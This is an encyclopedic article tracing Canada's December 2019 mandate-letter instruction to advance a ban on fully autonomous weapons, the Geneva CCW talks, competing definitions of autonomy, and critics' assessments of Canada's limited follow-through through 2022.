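# Canada's 2019 instruction to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and what followed

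## The weapons, the Geneva talks and Canada's position before December 2019

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. States have discussed such weapons in United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014. On 13 December 2019, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, instructed his foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, in a mandate letter to advance international efforts to ban them. Canadian prime ministers publish these letters to tell ministers what to accomplish, and the letters have political weight but no legal force. In the following years, Canada said it opposed fully autonomous weapons but withheld support for a treaty against them. By November 2026, the Geneva talks had produced no binding rules.

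Canada had taken part in the Geneva talks for years before Trudeau wrote his letter, but had never called for a ban. Its reasons for not doing so depended partly on the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, and states have never agreed on one.

### What makes a weapon fully autonomous

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Shapiro, 2019), written for Canada's Library of Parliament, describes three levels of autonomy in weapons. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human operator authorises the use of force. A supervised weapon runs by itself while an operator watches and can stop it at any moment. A fully autonomous weapon has no communication with an operator once launched or activated. Specialists often call these levels human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". An operator can also switch a single system between levels, so the label describes how a weapon is used as much as the machine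 itself.

The Harpy, a single-use drone from Israel Aerospace Industries, is the usual example of a weapon at the top of the scale. After launch, it circles over an area its operators chose beforehand, detects enemy radar and attacks it without human intervention. Shapiro lists China, Germany, India, South Korea and Turkey among the buyers. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can identify a human target and deliver warnings, but an operator has to enter a password before it fires.

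Whether the Harpy is a fully autonomous weapon depends on the definition. The US Department of Defense defines an "autonomous weapon system" as any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself after activation, and the Harpy seems to fit. A definition that the Canadian Bar Association published in 2019, based on the two "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, would also cover it. Britain's Ministry of Defence required that the machine "understand higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without relying on human oversight. France required that the weapon be able to go beyond the limits its operators had set. No weapon yet met the British or French definition. The disarmament group Article 36 reported in *Lords AI committee* that a House of Lords committee had called the British wording "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world.

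A ban based on the American definition could cover weapons that armies have already bought, while one based on the British definition would require governments to give up almost nothing for years. Canada had not chosen between them. Shapiro found no official Canadian definition of an autonomous weapon, only a defence department definition of "autonomous systems" in general, which officials had based on an American one.

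Campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", which Michael Binnington, writing for Mines Action Canada, explained as a human always making the decision whether to use force. Critics call the standard vague and point out that it has no basis in existing law. Binnington replied that the moral question comes first, and that a purely legal test might approve fully autonomous weapons where civilians seem to be absent, such as in outer space. He also doubted that human supervision is always enough, because an operator "on the loop" may not have time to assess the information the weapon provides.

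### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. From 2014, its members held informal expert meetings on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), a term that still has no agreed definition. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. The GGE can discuss and recommend, but it cannot start writing a treaty without a mandate from the CCW's members, who decide by consensus. As Human Rights Watch explained in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), the consensus rule allows a few states, or even one, to block an agreement the majority wants.

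The events of 2018 show how this works in practice. At the GGE's April meeting, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), Austria and other states proposed that members agree in November to negotiate a binding instrument. A group of African states wanted one "at the earliest", and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 125 countries, also called for binding prohibitions and regulations. Austria, Brazil and Chile made a formal proposal in August. But Russia and the United States firmly rejected negotiations, and in November the members agreed only to keep talking. A year later, in August 2019, the same two powers were still calling treaty negotiations "premature". Nor was a treaty the only thing at risk of a veto: Russia had opposed even voluntary codes of conduct, according to Project Ploughshares' *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy priority*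 (2020). (Project Ploughshares is a Canadian peace organisation and a member of the campaign for a ban.)

A ban is still possible under consensus, as Paul Hannon, executive director of Mines Action Canada, reminded delegates in April 2018. CCW members had already banned blinding laser weapons on ethical grounds, before anyone had used them in conflict, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had joined that protocol. Hannon (2018) added that the ban had not held back other uses of lasers, including military ones. The protocol is a good precedent for banning a weapon early, but a weaker one when states cannot agree how to define the weapon.

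### The landmine treaty as a model

In 2013, Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. Mines Action Canada, which had worked against landmines and other indiscriminate weapons for about two decades, was a co-founder. By January 2019 the coalition had 88 member organisations in 50 countries.

For these groups, the obvious model was the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Canada had led the diplomacy behind it, known as the Ottawa Process. The states that wanted a ban negotiated it outside the CCW, so opponents could not use the CCW's consensus rule to block it. States took a similar route to a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Campaigners asked Canada to lead again on autonomous weapons. Global News' *Stop killer war machines* lists Mines Action Canada as one of nine groups urging Ottawa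 to do so.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Human Rights Watch named China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States as heavy investors in autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares, in *Where does the world stand on killer robots?*, counted four of them (the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea) among the clear opponents of a new treaty. A ban without them would leave much of the development untouched. Project Ploughshares argued that a legal prohibition would still clarify the norms of warfare and shape military doctrine, though a government can reasonably doubt that. To follow the landmine model, Canada would also have had to be willing to work outside the CCW, and nothing its diplomats said before December 2019 suggested that it was.

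### Canada's position from 2013 to 2017

Canada supported the November 2013 proposal to open the talks, and Human Rights Watch recorded it as present at every CCW meeting on the subject from 2014 to 2019. The subject came up in Parliament as early as January 2014, in a written question about whether the defence department had supported research on fully autonomous weapons and whether it had any written rules on their use (openparliament.ca, 2014). In April 2015, under Stephen Harper's Conservative government, Canada told the Geneva meeting that it had "no plans to ever acquire" such weapons, so this assurance predates Trudeau's time in office.

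Trudeau's Liberals won the election that October. Before the vote, the party had written that autonomous weapons raised "new and serious ethical questions". It had promised to work with experts and civil society on "appropriate policies" to address their use and proliferation, but had not promised to seek a ban. Mines Action Canada quoted the passage in *2016: A year for action* (2016) and noted that the new government had yet to share any national policy.

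The government addressed the issue in a single sentence of its 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, which committed the Canadian Armed Forces to "appropriate human involvement" in the use of capabilities that can exert lethal force. The government did not explain what would make the involvement appropriate, or whether a human had to approve each attack. The phrase is closer to American policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", than to the meaningful human control that campaigners wanted. The United States opposed a treaty. Canada's commitment also covered only its own forces. At the UN General Assembly that autumn, Canada said that the subject needed a "deeper understanding" within the CCW.

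On 2 November 2017, more than 200 Canadian artificial intelligence researchers sent Prime Minister Justin Trudeau an open letter asking him to make Canada the 20th country to take a firm stand against "weaponizing AI". According to Mines Action Canada, they wanted him to announce support for a ban at the following week's meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and to commit Canada to working with other states on a new international agreement. Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa, who helped write the letter, argued in the *Globe and Mail* that AI must not "target and kill without meaningful human control".

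The government could not easily ignore the letter's co-writers. It had just put $125 million into a national AI strategy, and they included leaders of the three research centres taking part in it, as Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada pointed out in OpenCanada's *Why ‘killer robots’ are neither feminist nor ethical* (2019). The letter also weakened some states' objection in Geneva that a prohibition would damage AI research, because AI researchers were themselves asking for one.

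The government was slow to respond. Canada hosted the G7's innovation ministers in March 2018, and CHAT News Today's *Liberals urged to tackle killer robots at G7* described pressure on Trudeau from the international campaign and leading Canadian AI innovators. Two weeks later Hannon told the GGE that the letter's signatories were still waiting for a reply.

### The "premature" remark of May 2018

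Kennedy Stewart, a New Democratic Party member of Parliament from British Columbia, took up the researchers' case in a written question to the government. He asked when the prime minister would reply to them, and whether the government was working on a national policy that went beyond the "single sentence" in the defence policy and, if so, when it would consult Parliament. He also asked what it was doing to keep Canadian AI out of autonomous weapons, at home and abroad. The government answered on 1 June 2018 with a return, a document that it tables in the House instead of reading out. *House of Commons Hansard #306*, on openparliament.ca, therefore contains Stewart's question and a note that the government had tabled the return, but not the answer.

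At about the same time, the government gave its clearest view of a ban before the mandate letter. Shapiro reports that in May 2018 it called a ban "premature, given that the technology does not currently exist". This remark probably comes from a different document than the government's answer to Stewart. Shapiro cites Sessional Paper 8530-421-117, dated 30 May, for the remark. The return to Stewart is Sessional Paper 8555-421-1645, which the House of Commons of Canada's *Journals No. 306* (2018) record two days later. Every return to a written question in that day's *Journals* has a number that begins with 8555 and ends with the number of the question. The government may have told Stewart much the same thing, but the two references are not enough to establish that.

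The remark is a weak argument. Whether the technology existed depended on how it was defined, and Canada had no definition. Experts and governments disagreed about whether it existed, and anyone who counted the Harpy would have said it had existed for years. Campaigners were also asking for a pre-emptive ban, modelled on the blinding laser protocol, and such a ban is meant to come before the weapon exists.

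A better case for waiting comes from the American analyst Paul Scharre, who, in Shapiro's summary, named the constantly changing technology, the lack of an agreed definition and the difficulty of verifying compliance as obstacles to a ban. France and the Netherlands also argued that it was too early to know how the technology would develop. Project Ploughshares thought Canada "seemed to be part of" this wait-and-see group. Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, had also used the word "premature" in March 2018.

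### On the eve of the letter

Little changed over the next eighteen months. In January 2019, Hunt wrote that the short answer to where the government stood on autonomous weapons was "nowhere special". She hoped the longer answer was that the departments of foreign affairs, defence and innovation were still discussing the issue. An Ipsos poll commissioned by the campaign had found the previous month that about 60 per cent of Canadian respondents opposed such weapons and 15 per cent supported their use. Canada had attended all the Geneva talks, but Project Ploughshares, in *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, described the country as "more an observer than a participant" in them since 2014.

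Canada's last statement to the CCW before the mandate letter came at the members' meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019. In its *General exchange of views* (2019), the Government of Canada called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for discussing LAWS and supported another two years of work by the GGE. It said the legal debate should centre on compliance with international humanitarian law, including every state's duty to ensure that its own weapons are lawful. In armed conflict, this law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Canada also called the members' endorsement of a set of guiding principles "a very positive achievement". Human Rights Watch was more critical of those principles, which states had drawn up only to guide their own discussions.

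The statement did not call for a ban or ask to begin negotiating one. In a passage on explosive weapons in populated areas, the Canadian delegation said the CCW's past successes had "relied on narrowly defining the weapons" that members considered prohibiting. That is a fair warning for autonomous weapons too, but Canada did not offer a narrow definition of them. The members then scheduled four weeks of talks over 2020 and 2021 about "a normative and operational framework", wording that left open whether the result would be a treaty.

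In October 2019 the campaign counted 29 governments that wanted a legal ban on both developing and using such weapons. Canada was not one of them. It had no plans to acquire the weapons, but it did not support a new treaty to stop others from acquiring them.

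## The December 2019 instruction and its place in later mandate letters

In his December 2019 mandate letter, Trudeau instructed his foreign minister, Champagne, to work for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The government had called a ban "premature" nineteen months earlier, and its delegation in Geneva had not mentioned this aim a month before the letter. How firm a commitment this was depends on what mandate letters are for and on how Trudeau worded this one.

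### What a mandate letter can require

Canadian prime ministers used to send mandate letters to their ministers in private. Trudeau began publishing them in November 2015, and section 73 of the *Access to Information Act* (2019) later required the prime minister to publish any letter that sets a minister's mandate within 30 days of issuing it. The section does not require anyone to carry out what the letter contains. When the Prime Minister's Office released the 2019 letters, it said they would help Canadians "hold the government to account", but also that they were "not an exhaustive list" of a minister's files.

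Each set of Trudeau's letters contained some 800 commitments, so any single item competed with many others for attention. That figure comes from a Policy Options article (2025) by Allen Sutherland, who worked on the letters as a senior official in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. He wrote that the commitments tended to be transcribed directly from the election platform. Every minister needed a few, if only to justify a place in the ministry. In 2015 he took Trudeau through all 35 letters in a two-hour briefing, which is less than four minutes a letter.

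To track progress on the mandate letters, the government created a Results and Delivery Unit in the Privy Council Office and a public website, the Mandate Letter Tracker. The Government of Canada's *The Mandate Letter Tracker and the Results and Delivery approach* explains the method. Officials turned each bullet point into a commitment and gave it a status, ranging from "Completed – fully met" to "Not being pursued". Commitments with no expected end date had a separate status, "progress made toward ongoing goal", and the example given was an instruction to advance human rights and gender equality internationally. An instruction to "advance" efforts towards a ban would have fitted easily in this category, which allows a government to report progress for years without reaching the goal.

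### The wording of the instruction

The Prime Minister's Office's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter* (2019) has nine main priorities. Under the third, on supporting democracy, human rights, international law and press freedom abroad, Trudeau gave Champagne six tasks. The fifth was to "advance international efforts to ban the development and use" of what he called "fully autonomous weapons systems".

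Trudeau set no deadline for seeking a ban, named no forum and promised no money. He was more specific elsewhere in the letter. A new cultural diplomacy strategy was to include at least one international mission a year, and institutions such as the International Criminal Court were to get additional resources. He told Champagne to work with the defence minister on peace operations but named no cabinet partner for autonomous weapons, although the defence department would have had to comply with any resulting ban.

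The instruction to "advance international efforts" required diplomacy. Champagne could comply without a Canadian law against the weapons or any new rule for the Canadian Armed Forces. It is less clear whether he could comply without calling for a treaty. In December 2019, the members of the Geneva talks had not agreed to negotiate anything, while campaigners and 29 governments were pushing for a treaty. A minister who only supported more talks in Geneva could say he was advancing international efforts. The word "advance" allows that reading, but it is a weak one, because the stated purpose was a ban, and neither talks nor voluntary principles prohibit anything.

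"Development and use" goes further than China's call for a ban on use alone, but not as far as Algeria's 2016 position, which Human Rights Watch recorded as also prohibiting acquisition, testing and transfer. Including development makes a ban more useful, because armies could not stockpile the weapons for a future war. It also makes a ban harder to check, because an inspector looking at a drone might not see whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled. Shapiro pointed out that autonomous weapons differ from traditional ones more in their software than in their hardware, and that better software might let existing remotely controlled drones operate by themselves.

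The hardest words in the instruction to interpret are "fully autonomous". Under Britain's definition, no such weapon existed yet, while Human Rights Watch used the phrase for any system that lacks meaningful human control, a much larger group. Canada still had no definition, so a minister could accept the instruction in full and decide later how many weapons it covered. If it adopted the British definition, Canada could support a ban while disagreeing with almost none of its allies about the weapons they were building.

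### The promise in the Liberal platform

Trudeau wrote that the priorities in the letter "draw heavily" on his party's election platform, and the instruction on autonomous weapons plainly did. In *A Real Plan for the Middle Class* (2019), the Liberal Party of Canada promised to "take a leadership role" in seeing that new technology is used ethically. It would do so by "developing and supporting international protocols" that would ban both developing and using fully autonomous weapons systems.

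Both documents describe the weapons in the same way, but the platform promises stronger action. It includes a leadership role and the development of protocols, which are legal texts like the one that bans blinding lasers. A government that "develops" protocols has to propose them or help draft them. The December instruction replaced both commitments with "advance international efforts".

Other promises from the same list of five changed less. The plan to transfer the seized assets of human rights abusers to their victims reappears in the letter almost word for word, including the phrase "appropriate judicial oversight", as does the purpose of a proposed Canadian centre for peace and good government. The looser wording on weapons therefore looks like more than routine shortening, but this does not prove that anyone meant to weaken the promise. An official may simply have wanted a phrase that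 did not tie Champagne to one kind of agreement.

The promise had attracted little attention during the campaign. VoteMate's *Artificial Intelligence platforms* (2019), a comparison of the parties, listed a Green promise to ban autonomous weapons and a note that the site had no Liberal policies on AI. The Liberal promise had still not reached Geneva by November 2019, although the party had won an election on the platform that contained it.

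### First reactions

Many readers took the instruction to be stronger than it was. Global News reported that Champagne's mandate included a request to "ban" the weapons, omitting that he was supposed to advance international efforts to do so. Mines Action Canada called it "pretty big news" after years of Canada "waffling". The group expected Canada to join Austria, Brazil and Chile in working actively for a ban, and thought states could achieve one in two to three years with enough support and political will. It planned to watch whether Champagne drew up a strategy with his colleagues in defence, innovation, public safety and justice.

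Project Ploughshares saw "a real opportunity to show leadership" and said Canada would need a national policy that openly supported meaningful human control, especially over selecting and attacking targets. Canada would also have to build support for a ban abroad and inside its own government, where the defence department might "feel constrained". If the CCW stayed deadlocked, Project Ploughshares said, Canada should explore other forums with like-minded states and could host its own meetings, as Brazil and Japan were doing.

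Project Ploughshares also wanted Canada to give up a legal argument. The Ploughshares Monitor's *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020) described Canada's earlier view as being that no ban was needed because existing international humanitarian law already made weapons that decide on their own illegal. Project Ploughshares replied that this law applies to people, not algorithms, and that states had not agreed whom to hold responsible when an algorithm chooses the target. It might be a commander who made no decision about the attack, or an operator who did little more than approve it. Canada's argument was in any case a better reason for thinking a treaty unnecessary than for opposing one, since a law-abiding state gives up nothing by agreeing to ban weapons that are already illegal.

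Shapiro, writing for the Library of Parliament, was more cautious. On 20 December 2019, a week after the letter, she wrote that the government had "not issued a formal statement supporting a ban" and was still not on the campaign's list of 29 governments. Yet on the next page she contrasted "Canada's support for such a ban" with the positions of France, Britain and the United States. Both descriptions were defensible, because the prime minister had told his minister to seek a ban but Canada had not told other governments that it supported one.

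Officials took up the instruction. On 12 February 2020, the security branch of Canada's foreign ministry sent Champagne a memorandum, listed in the government's public records as Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020). The rest of the title repeats the instruction almost exactly. The listing does not include the memorandum's text but classifies it as "For Information", so officials were briefing the minister rather than asking him for a decision.

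In August 2020 Human Rights Watch named 30 states that had called for a ban since 2013, and Canada was not one of them. Human Rights Watch mentioned Trudeau's letter in its entry on Canada but added that Canadian officials had not supported calls to negotiate a new treaty. The increase from the campaign's count of 29 probably does not mean that another state had joined, because Human Rights Watch included China in its total. The campaign had listed China separately because China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons.

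Canada would have been the first NATO member on Human Rights Watch's list of 30 countries. In the mandate letter, Trudeau had also asked Champagne to continue Canada's "substantive engagement" with the alliance. Human Rights Watch also left out Belgium, another NATO member. Belgium's parliament had endorsed a ban on using the weapons in 2018, but its officials had not explicitly proposed new international law.

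### The Garneau and Joly letters

Marc Garneau replaced Champagne in January 2021 and received a supplementary letter on the 15th. In the Prime Minister's Office's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021), Trudeau told him that "nothing in this letter replaces any previous commitments or expectations". The instruction on autonomous weapons therefore still applied, though Trudeau did not mention it. He listed six commitments for Garneau to carry out "on a priority basis", including relations with the United States, access to vaccines abroad and the response to Iran's downing of a Ukrainian airliner. Project Ploughshares had already complained in *Canada’s efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons* that Champagne and his officials did not appear to have engaged with the issue in 2020.

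Mélanie Joly's letter, which the Prime Minister's Office (2021) published on 16 December 2021, contains no reference to autonomous weapons and no clause keeping earlier commitments in force. It lists 21 main commitments, so lack of space does not explain the omission. Trudeau carried over Arctic sovereignty, cultural diplomacy and the proposed centre for democracy and good governance from Champagne's letter. He also asked Joly to help promote "norms-based" behaviour in cyberspace and to help make Canada a leader "in the digital domain", and a commitment on autonomous weapons would have fitted with either request.

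The government did not announce that it had abandoned the goal. Joly's letter also dropped the International Criminal Court, which Canada continued to support. Since mandate letters are not exhaustive, Joly could still have sought a ban without a written instruction, but she had no published commitment to answer for. The instruction had been in force for almost exactly two years, and it lapsed in the same month that CCW members had set as their target for results.

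Joly's letter lasted longer than usual. Ministers were still working from their 2021 letters 70 days after Trudeau reshuffled his cabinet on 26 July 2023, according to The Hill Times' *‘Lack of direction’*.

### The missing progress report

The government does not appear to have published any progress report on the instruction. Trudeau's letter to Champagne promised "tracking and publicly reporting on the progress of our commitments", but the Government of Canada's *Mandate Letter Tracker* covers progress only up to 20 June 2019, almost six months before Trudeau signed the letter. Officials had designed the tracker to keep a commitment listed even if a later letter dropped it. If they had continued to update it under that rule, they would have had to report a status for the autonomous weapons commitment after 2021 as well.

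The government's Results and Delivery Unit tracked work on the mandate letters, according to a statement of 30 April 2021 on openparliament.ca. At least one department also had its own system. The immigration department's *Mandate Letter Commitment (MLC) Tracker* (IRCC, 2021) lists one commitment as "progressing with challenges" and explains why. Global Affairs Canada may have kept a similar record on autonomous weapons, but if so, it has not been made public.

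A member of Parliament later asked in a written question how many of the 2021 commitments the government had completed, acted on or stopped pursuing, broken down by minister. The December 2023 answer (openparliament.ca, 2023) consisted of links to the list of commitments, the public accounts, spending estimates, budgets and government news releases. None of these can replace a status report, especially for diplomacy that had no budget of its own. Even a full answer would not have covered autonomous weapons, because the 2021 letters no longer mentioned them.

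### Carney's single letter

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as prime minister in 2025, replaced individual letters with a single letter to his whole cabinet on 21 May 2025. The Prime Minister's Office's *Mandate Letter* (2025) sets out seven priorities for the government as a whole, including a new economic and security relationship with the United States, cheaper housing and stronger armed forces. Ministers were to work out for themselves how they could contribute and to identify the "key goals and measures of success" for judging their results. Carney did not say in the letter whether he would publish those goals and measures.

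Sutherland, who also helped with this letter, thought the new format would give ministers and public servants more freedom to propose ways to meet the government's goals. He suggested that Carney had less need to copy out a platform that had mattered little to his victory, and that he wanted to distinguish himself from Trudeau. Observers quoted in The Hill Times' *Carney benches Trudeau’s ‘Hallmark card’ mandate letter format* also preferred the new format to Trudeau's "rambling" letters, some of which exceeded 3,000 words, compared with about 800 for Carney's.

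Autonomous weapons do not appear in Carney's letter, but this is much weaker evidence of a policy change than their absence from the letter to Joly. Carney gave no minister an individual list, so hardly any specific diplomatic goal could have appeared. He did mention artificial intelligence, as a source of new careers for Canadians and a way to make government more productive.

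## Canada in the talks from 2020 to 2022, and the criticism of its follow-through

Champagne spoke to the Montreal Council on Foreign Relations two months after receiving the mandate letter and did not mention autonomous weapons. His officials had sent him their memorandum on the instruction only nine days earlier. His priorities in the speech were Iran's downing of Flight PS752, relations with China and Canada's campaign for a seat on the UN Security Council (Government of Canada, *Address by Minister of Foreign Affairs to the Montreal Council*, 2020). He also praised a former foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, as the "architect" of the landmine treaty, the model campaigners wanted Canada to follow.

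One speech is weak evidence of neglect, especially in a month when Canada was seeking answers from Iran and the release of two citizens detained in China. However, Champagne did mention ocean plastics and the protection of children in armed conflict. In the spring 2020 issue of The Ploughshares Monitor, Project Ploughshares accepted that he might still intend to carry out the instruction despite the omission, but thought Canada needed to put more resources and effort into it.

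According to the same article, the government had to take a strong position in favour of a ban, win the defence department's support for it, explain what made human involvement "appropriate", and identify any cases in which human control was unnecessary. Canada already had standards on fairness, bias and explainable decisions for the AI used in government services, and Project Ploughshares wanted similar standards for the military.

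### The September 2020 meeting

The pandemic delayed the GGE's June 2020 meeting to 21 to 25 September, when some delegates met in Geneva and others joined online. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020) lists Canada among the 56 states that took part. But Canada does not appear in the day-by-day list of speakers in *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) reports that 46 states spoke and that at least 30 of them used the term "human control".

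Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada addressed the meeting from his office in Ottawa. He told delegates that ambitious political guidance, such as the Canadian mandate letter, was "not being matched by ambition in the CCW". He was criticising the talks as a whole and did not accuse Canada's delegation, although his description fitted it. Mines Action Canada published the statement without a date, but he probably gave it on Friday 25 September 2020. Reaching Critical Will lists a speaker from the group that day, and Hannon thanked delegates for the "robust debate this week". The group also spoke in September 2021, but on a Monday, the second day of a session.

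Hannon also answered Canada's November 2019 argument that the CCW's past successes relied on narrow definitions. He pointed out that the blinding laser protocol does not define a laser weapon. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That is still a narrow description, so the precedent partly supports Canada's argument. States can manage without a technical definition if they agree on what they object to, but they had not agreed on how much human control over autonomous weapons was too little.

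In its own account of the meeting, the international campaign named France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States as the states that had called a new treaty "premature", and did not single out Canada. The campaign wanted CCW members to open negotiations by their Review Conference in December 2021 or take the work to another forum.

### Canada's commentary on the guiding principles

Canada set out its position in writing in 2021, when Garneau was foreign minister. In 2019, CCW members had endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The Government of Canada's *Commentary by Canada on the operationalization of the Guiding Principles* explains how Canada put each principle into practice. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists the commentary among the contributions to the 2021 talks,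 and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* places Canada's papers between April and June.

In the commentary, Canada came closer than it had before to defining fully autonomous weapons. It wrote that they would "leave no room for appropriate human involvement" and were unacceptable for that reason. They could be lethal or non-lethal. Lethal autonomous weapons systems "would be less than fully autonomous". This distinction is odd because lethal autonomous weapons systems were the subject of the GGE's talks in Geneva, so on Canada's reading the talks were about different weapons from the ones Trudeau wanted to ban.

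The definition also depends on what counts as appropriate involvement. Canada said the term covered both human judgment, the American expression, and human control, the campaigners' expression. It gave examples of where people should exercise judgment, from research, procurement and testing through to target selection, weapons release and reviews after an attack. Every government weapon involves human judgment in procurement and testing, so if that were enough, hardly any weapon would be fully autonomous. If a person also had to choose each target, a weapon like the Harpy might count as fully autonomous. Canada did not say how much involvement was enough, and in 2024 it was still asking states to agree on where to draw the line.

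A ban on fully autonomous weapons can have almost no effect if it defines them too narrowly. Article 36's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* raises this concern about a position in the talks, without naming Canada. Article 36 found it implausible that anyone would deliberately develop a weapon outside any form of human control. It feared that states could claim the term "fully autonomous weapons" as their own while accepting no real constraint on autonomy.

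Canada's position on a ban had changed since 2019. In the commentary, it said that no one could use fully autonomous weapons in compliance with humanitarian law and that it was "therefore" committed to advancing international efforts to ban them. According to Project Ploughshares, Canada had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from the same legal premise.

But Canada did not propose a ban. At the end of the commentary it wrote that "further discussion within the CCW is required before calling for a particular outcome". It offered no treaty text, negotiating mandate or end date for the discussion. Its practical proposals concerned national legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful, and it was willing to explore sharing information about them. It also relied on its own review to address the principle on hacking, terrorism and proliferation, though a review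 of Canadian weapons can do little to stop anyone else from acquiring them.

### The 2021 sessions and the Review Conference

The talks had barely restarted. Russia did not attend the September 2020 meeting and later insisted that the meeting had "no official status". The dispute was one reason that November's CCW meeting was postponed, and members did not agree on new dates until April 2021. Acheson (2021) reported in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* that delegates discussed their written papers in informal online consultations that summer because Russia objected to formal sessions that were not fully in person.

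Canada was no longer silent when formal sessions resumed in August. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as a speaker on ten of the 20 meeting days, spread over all three sessions. It also submitted a second national paper, on possible recommendations, and joined Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States in a written contribution. The same five governments and South Korea submitted a joint working paper. Canada was therefore working with this group well before the March 2022 proposal that drew most of the criticism.

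Most members called for a binding instrument at the autumn session, according to Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021). The GGE nevertheless ended the year without a substantive report. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) attributed much of that failure to Russia and a few other states, particularly India and Cuba. The Belgian chair could only issue the draft as his own summary, which left the Review Conference little to build on.

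The conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021 and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Okello and Niazi (2023), in *Running Out of Time for the Desecuritization of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. They wrote that Canadian officials had not endorsed treaty talks, but did not accuse Canada of blocking a mandate. According to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*, members gave the GGE ten more days in 2022 to consider "possible measures". Canada's instruction lapsed on the fourth day of the conference, when Joly's mandate letter was published.

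### The two proposals of March 2022

The GGE met again on 7 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia complained that air travel restrictions were unfair to its diplomats, and the talks continued informally after two days of argument over procedure. Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed a set of principles and good practices. On 11 March, Switzerland introduced a separate paper on behalf of 23 states (Switzerland 2022).

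The six governments' text, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), has a section on weapons "prohibited from use in all circumstances". The section restates existing prohibitions on weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. The text also adds some guidance on design. For example, developers must not design weapons to attack civilians, or give them autonomous functions for attacks that would not be the responsibility of a human command.

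The text often uses the word "must", but its section on implementation is much weaker. States "intend to" implement the principles "as appropriate" and to share their national policies "on a voluntary basis". Project Ploughshares wrote that the principles "appear to be voluntary", but the text supports saying outright that they are. A government could endorse the whole text without taking on any new legal obligation.

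The text describes weapons whose operators rely on autonomous functions to select and attack targets without identifying a specific target beforehand, which fits the Harpy well. The six governments considered the good practices particularly relevant to these weapons and did not propose banning them as a class. The text mentions neither fully autonomous weapons nor "appropriate human involvement", Canada's preferred phrase.

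In the other paper, which the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022) circulated that August, the 23 states called for rules to ensure "sufficient human involvement and oversight". They considered weapons that select and attack targets without any human control to be unlawful and ethically questionable. They wanted states to commit to working together to prohibit weapons too unpredictable or hard to control to meet legal requirements. For other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use. They said voluntary measures could complement international rules but were "not a replacement" for them.

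The two papers overlap in practical content. The six governments also listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as measures that states could use to reduce the risk of unintended attacks, and they went into more detail than the 23 on testing, training and legal reviews. But the six presented the limits as good practice, while the 23 treated them as a subject for agreed international regulation. The paper from the 23 set out commitments for future work, but it was not a draft treaty and did not explicitly demand a binding instrument. Ten of its sponsors made that demand in a third paper, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022).

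Canada could have supported more than one of the papers. Switzerland said the joint submission was "not mutually exclusive of other proposals" and invited other states to co-sponsor it at any time. Canada was still not a sponsor when the paper came out as an official document five months later.

At online talks on 26 and 27 April, Australia called the six-state proposal a "realistic deliverable" for the year, and the United States argued that the other papers were only about future work. France also supported the proposal. Austria replied that states could not agree to just anything for the sake of a result, and Ireland said that they should agree on prohibitions and regulations before turning to codes of conduct. Panama asked what good practices could be based on if the states developing the weapons maintained that they did not yet exist. Canada had used much the same point in 2018 to call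 a ban premature. Acheson (2022), in *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*, reported remarks from the other five sponsors at these talks, but none from Canada.

### The verdict of 2022

Project Ploughshares gave its harshest assessment that summer in *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022), published in The Ploughshares Monitor. It said the mandate "was never implemented", called Canada's choice of proposal "notable (and perhaps disheartening)", and wrote that silence had long been a "standard feature" of Canada's part in the talks. Canadian diplomats did not appear to be present for most of the discussion at the April sessions.

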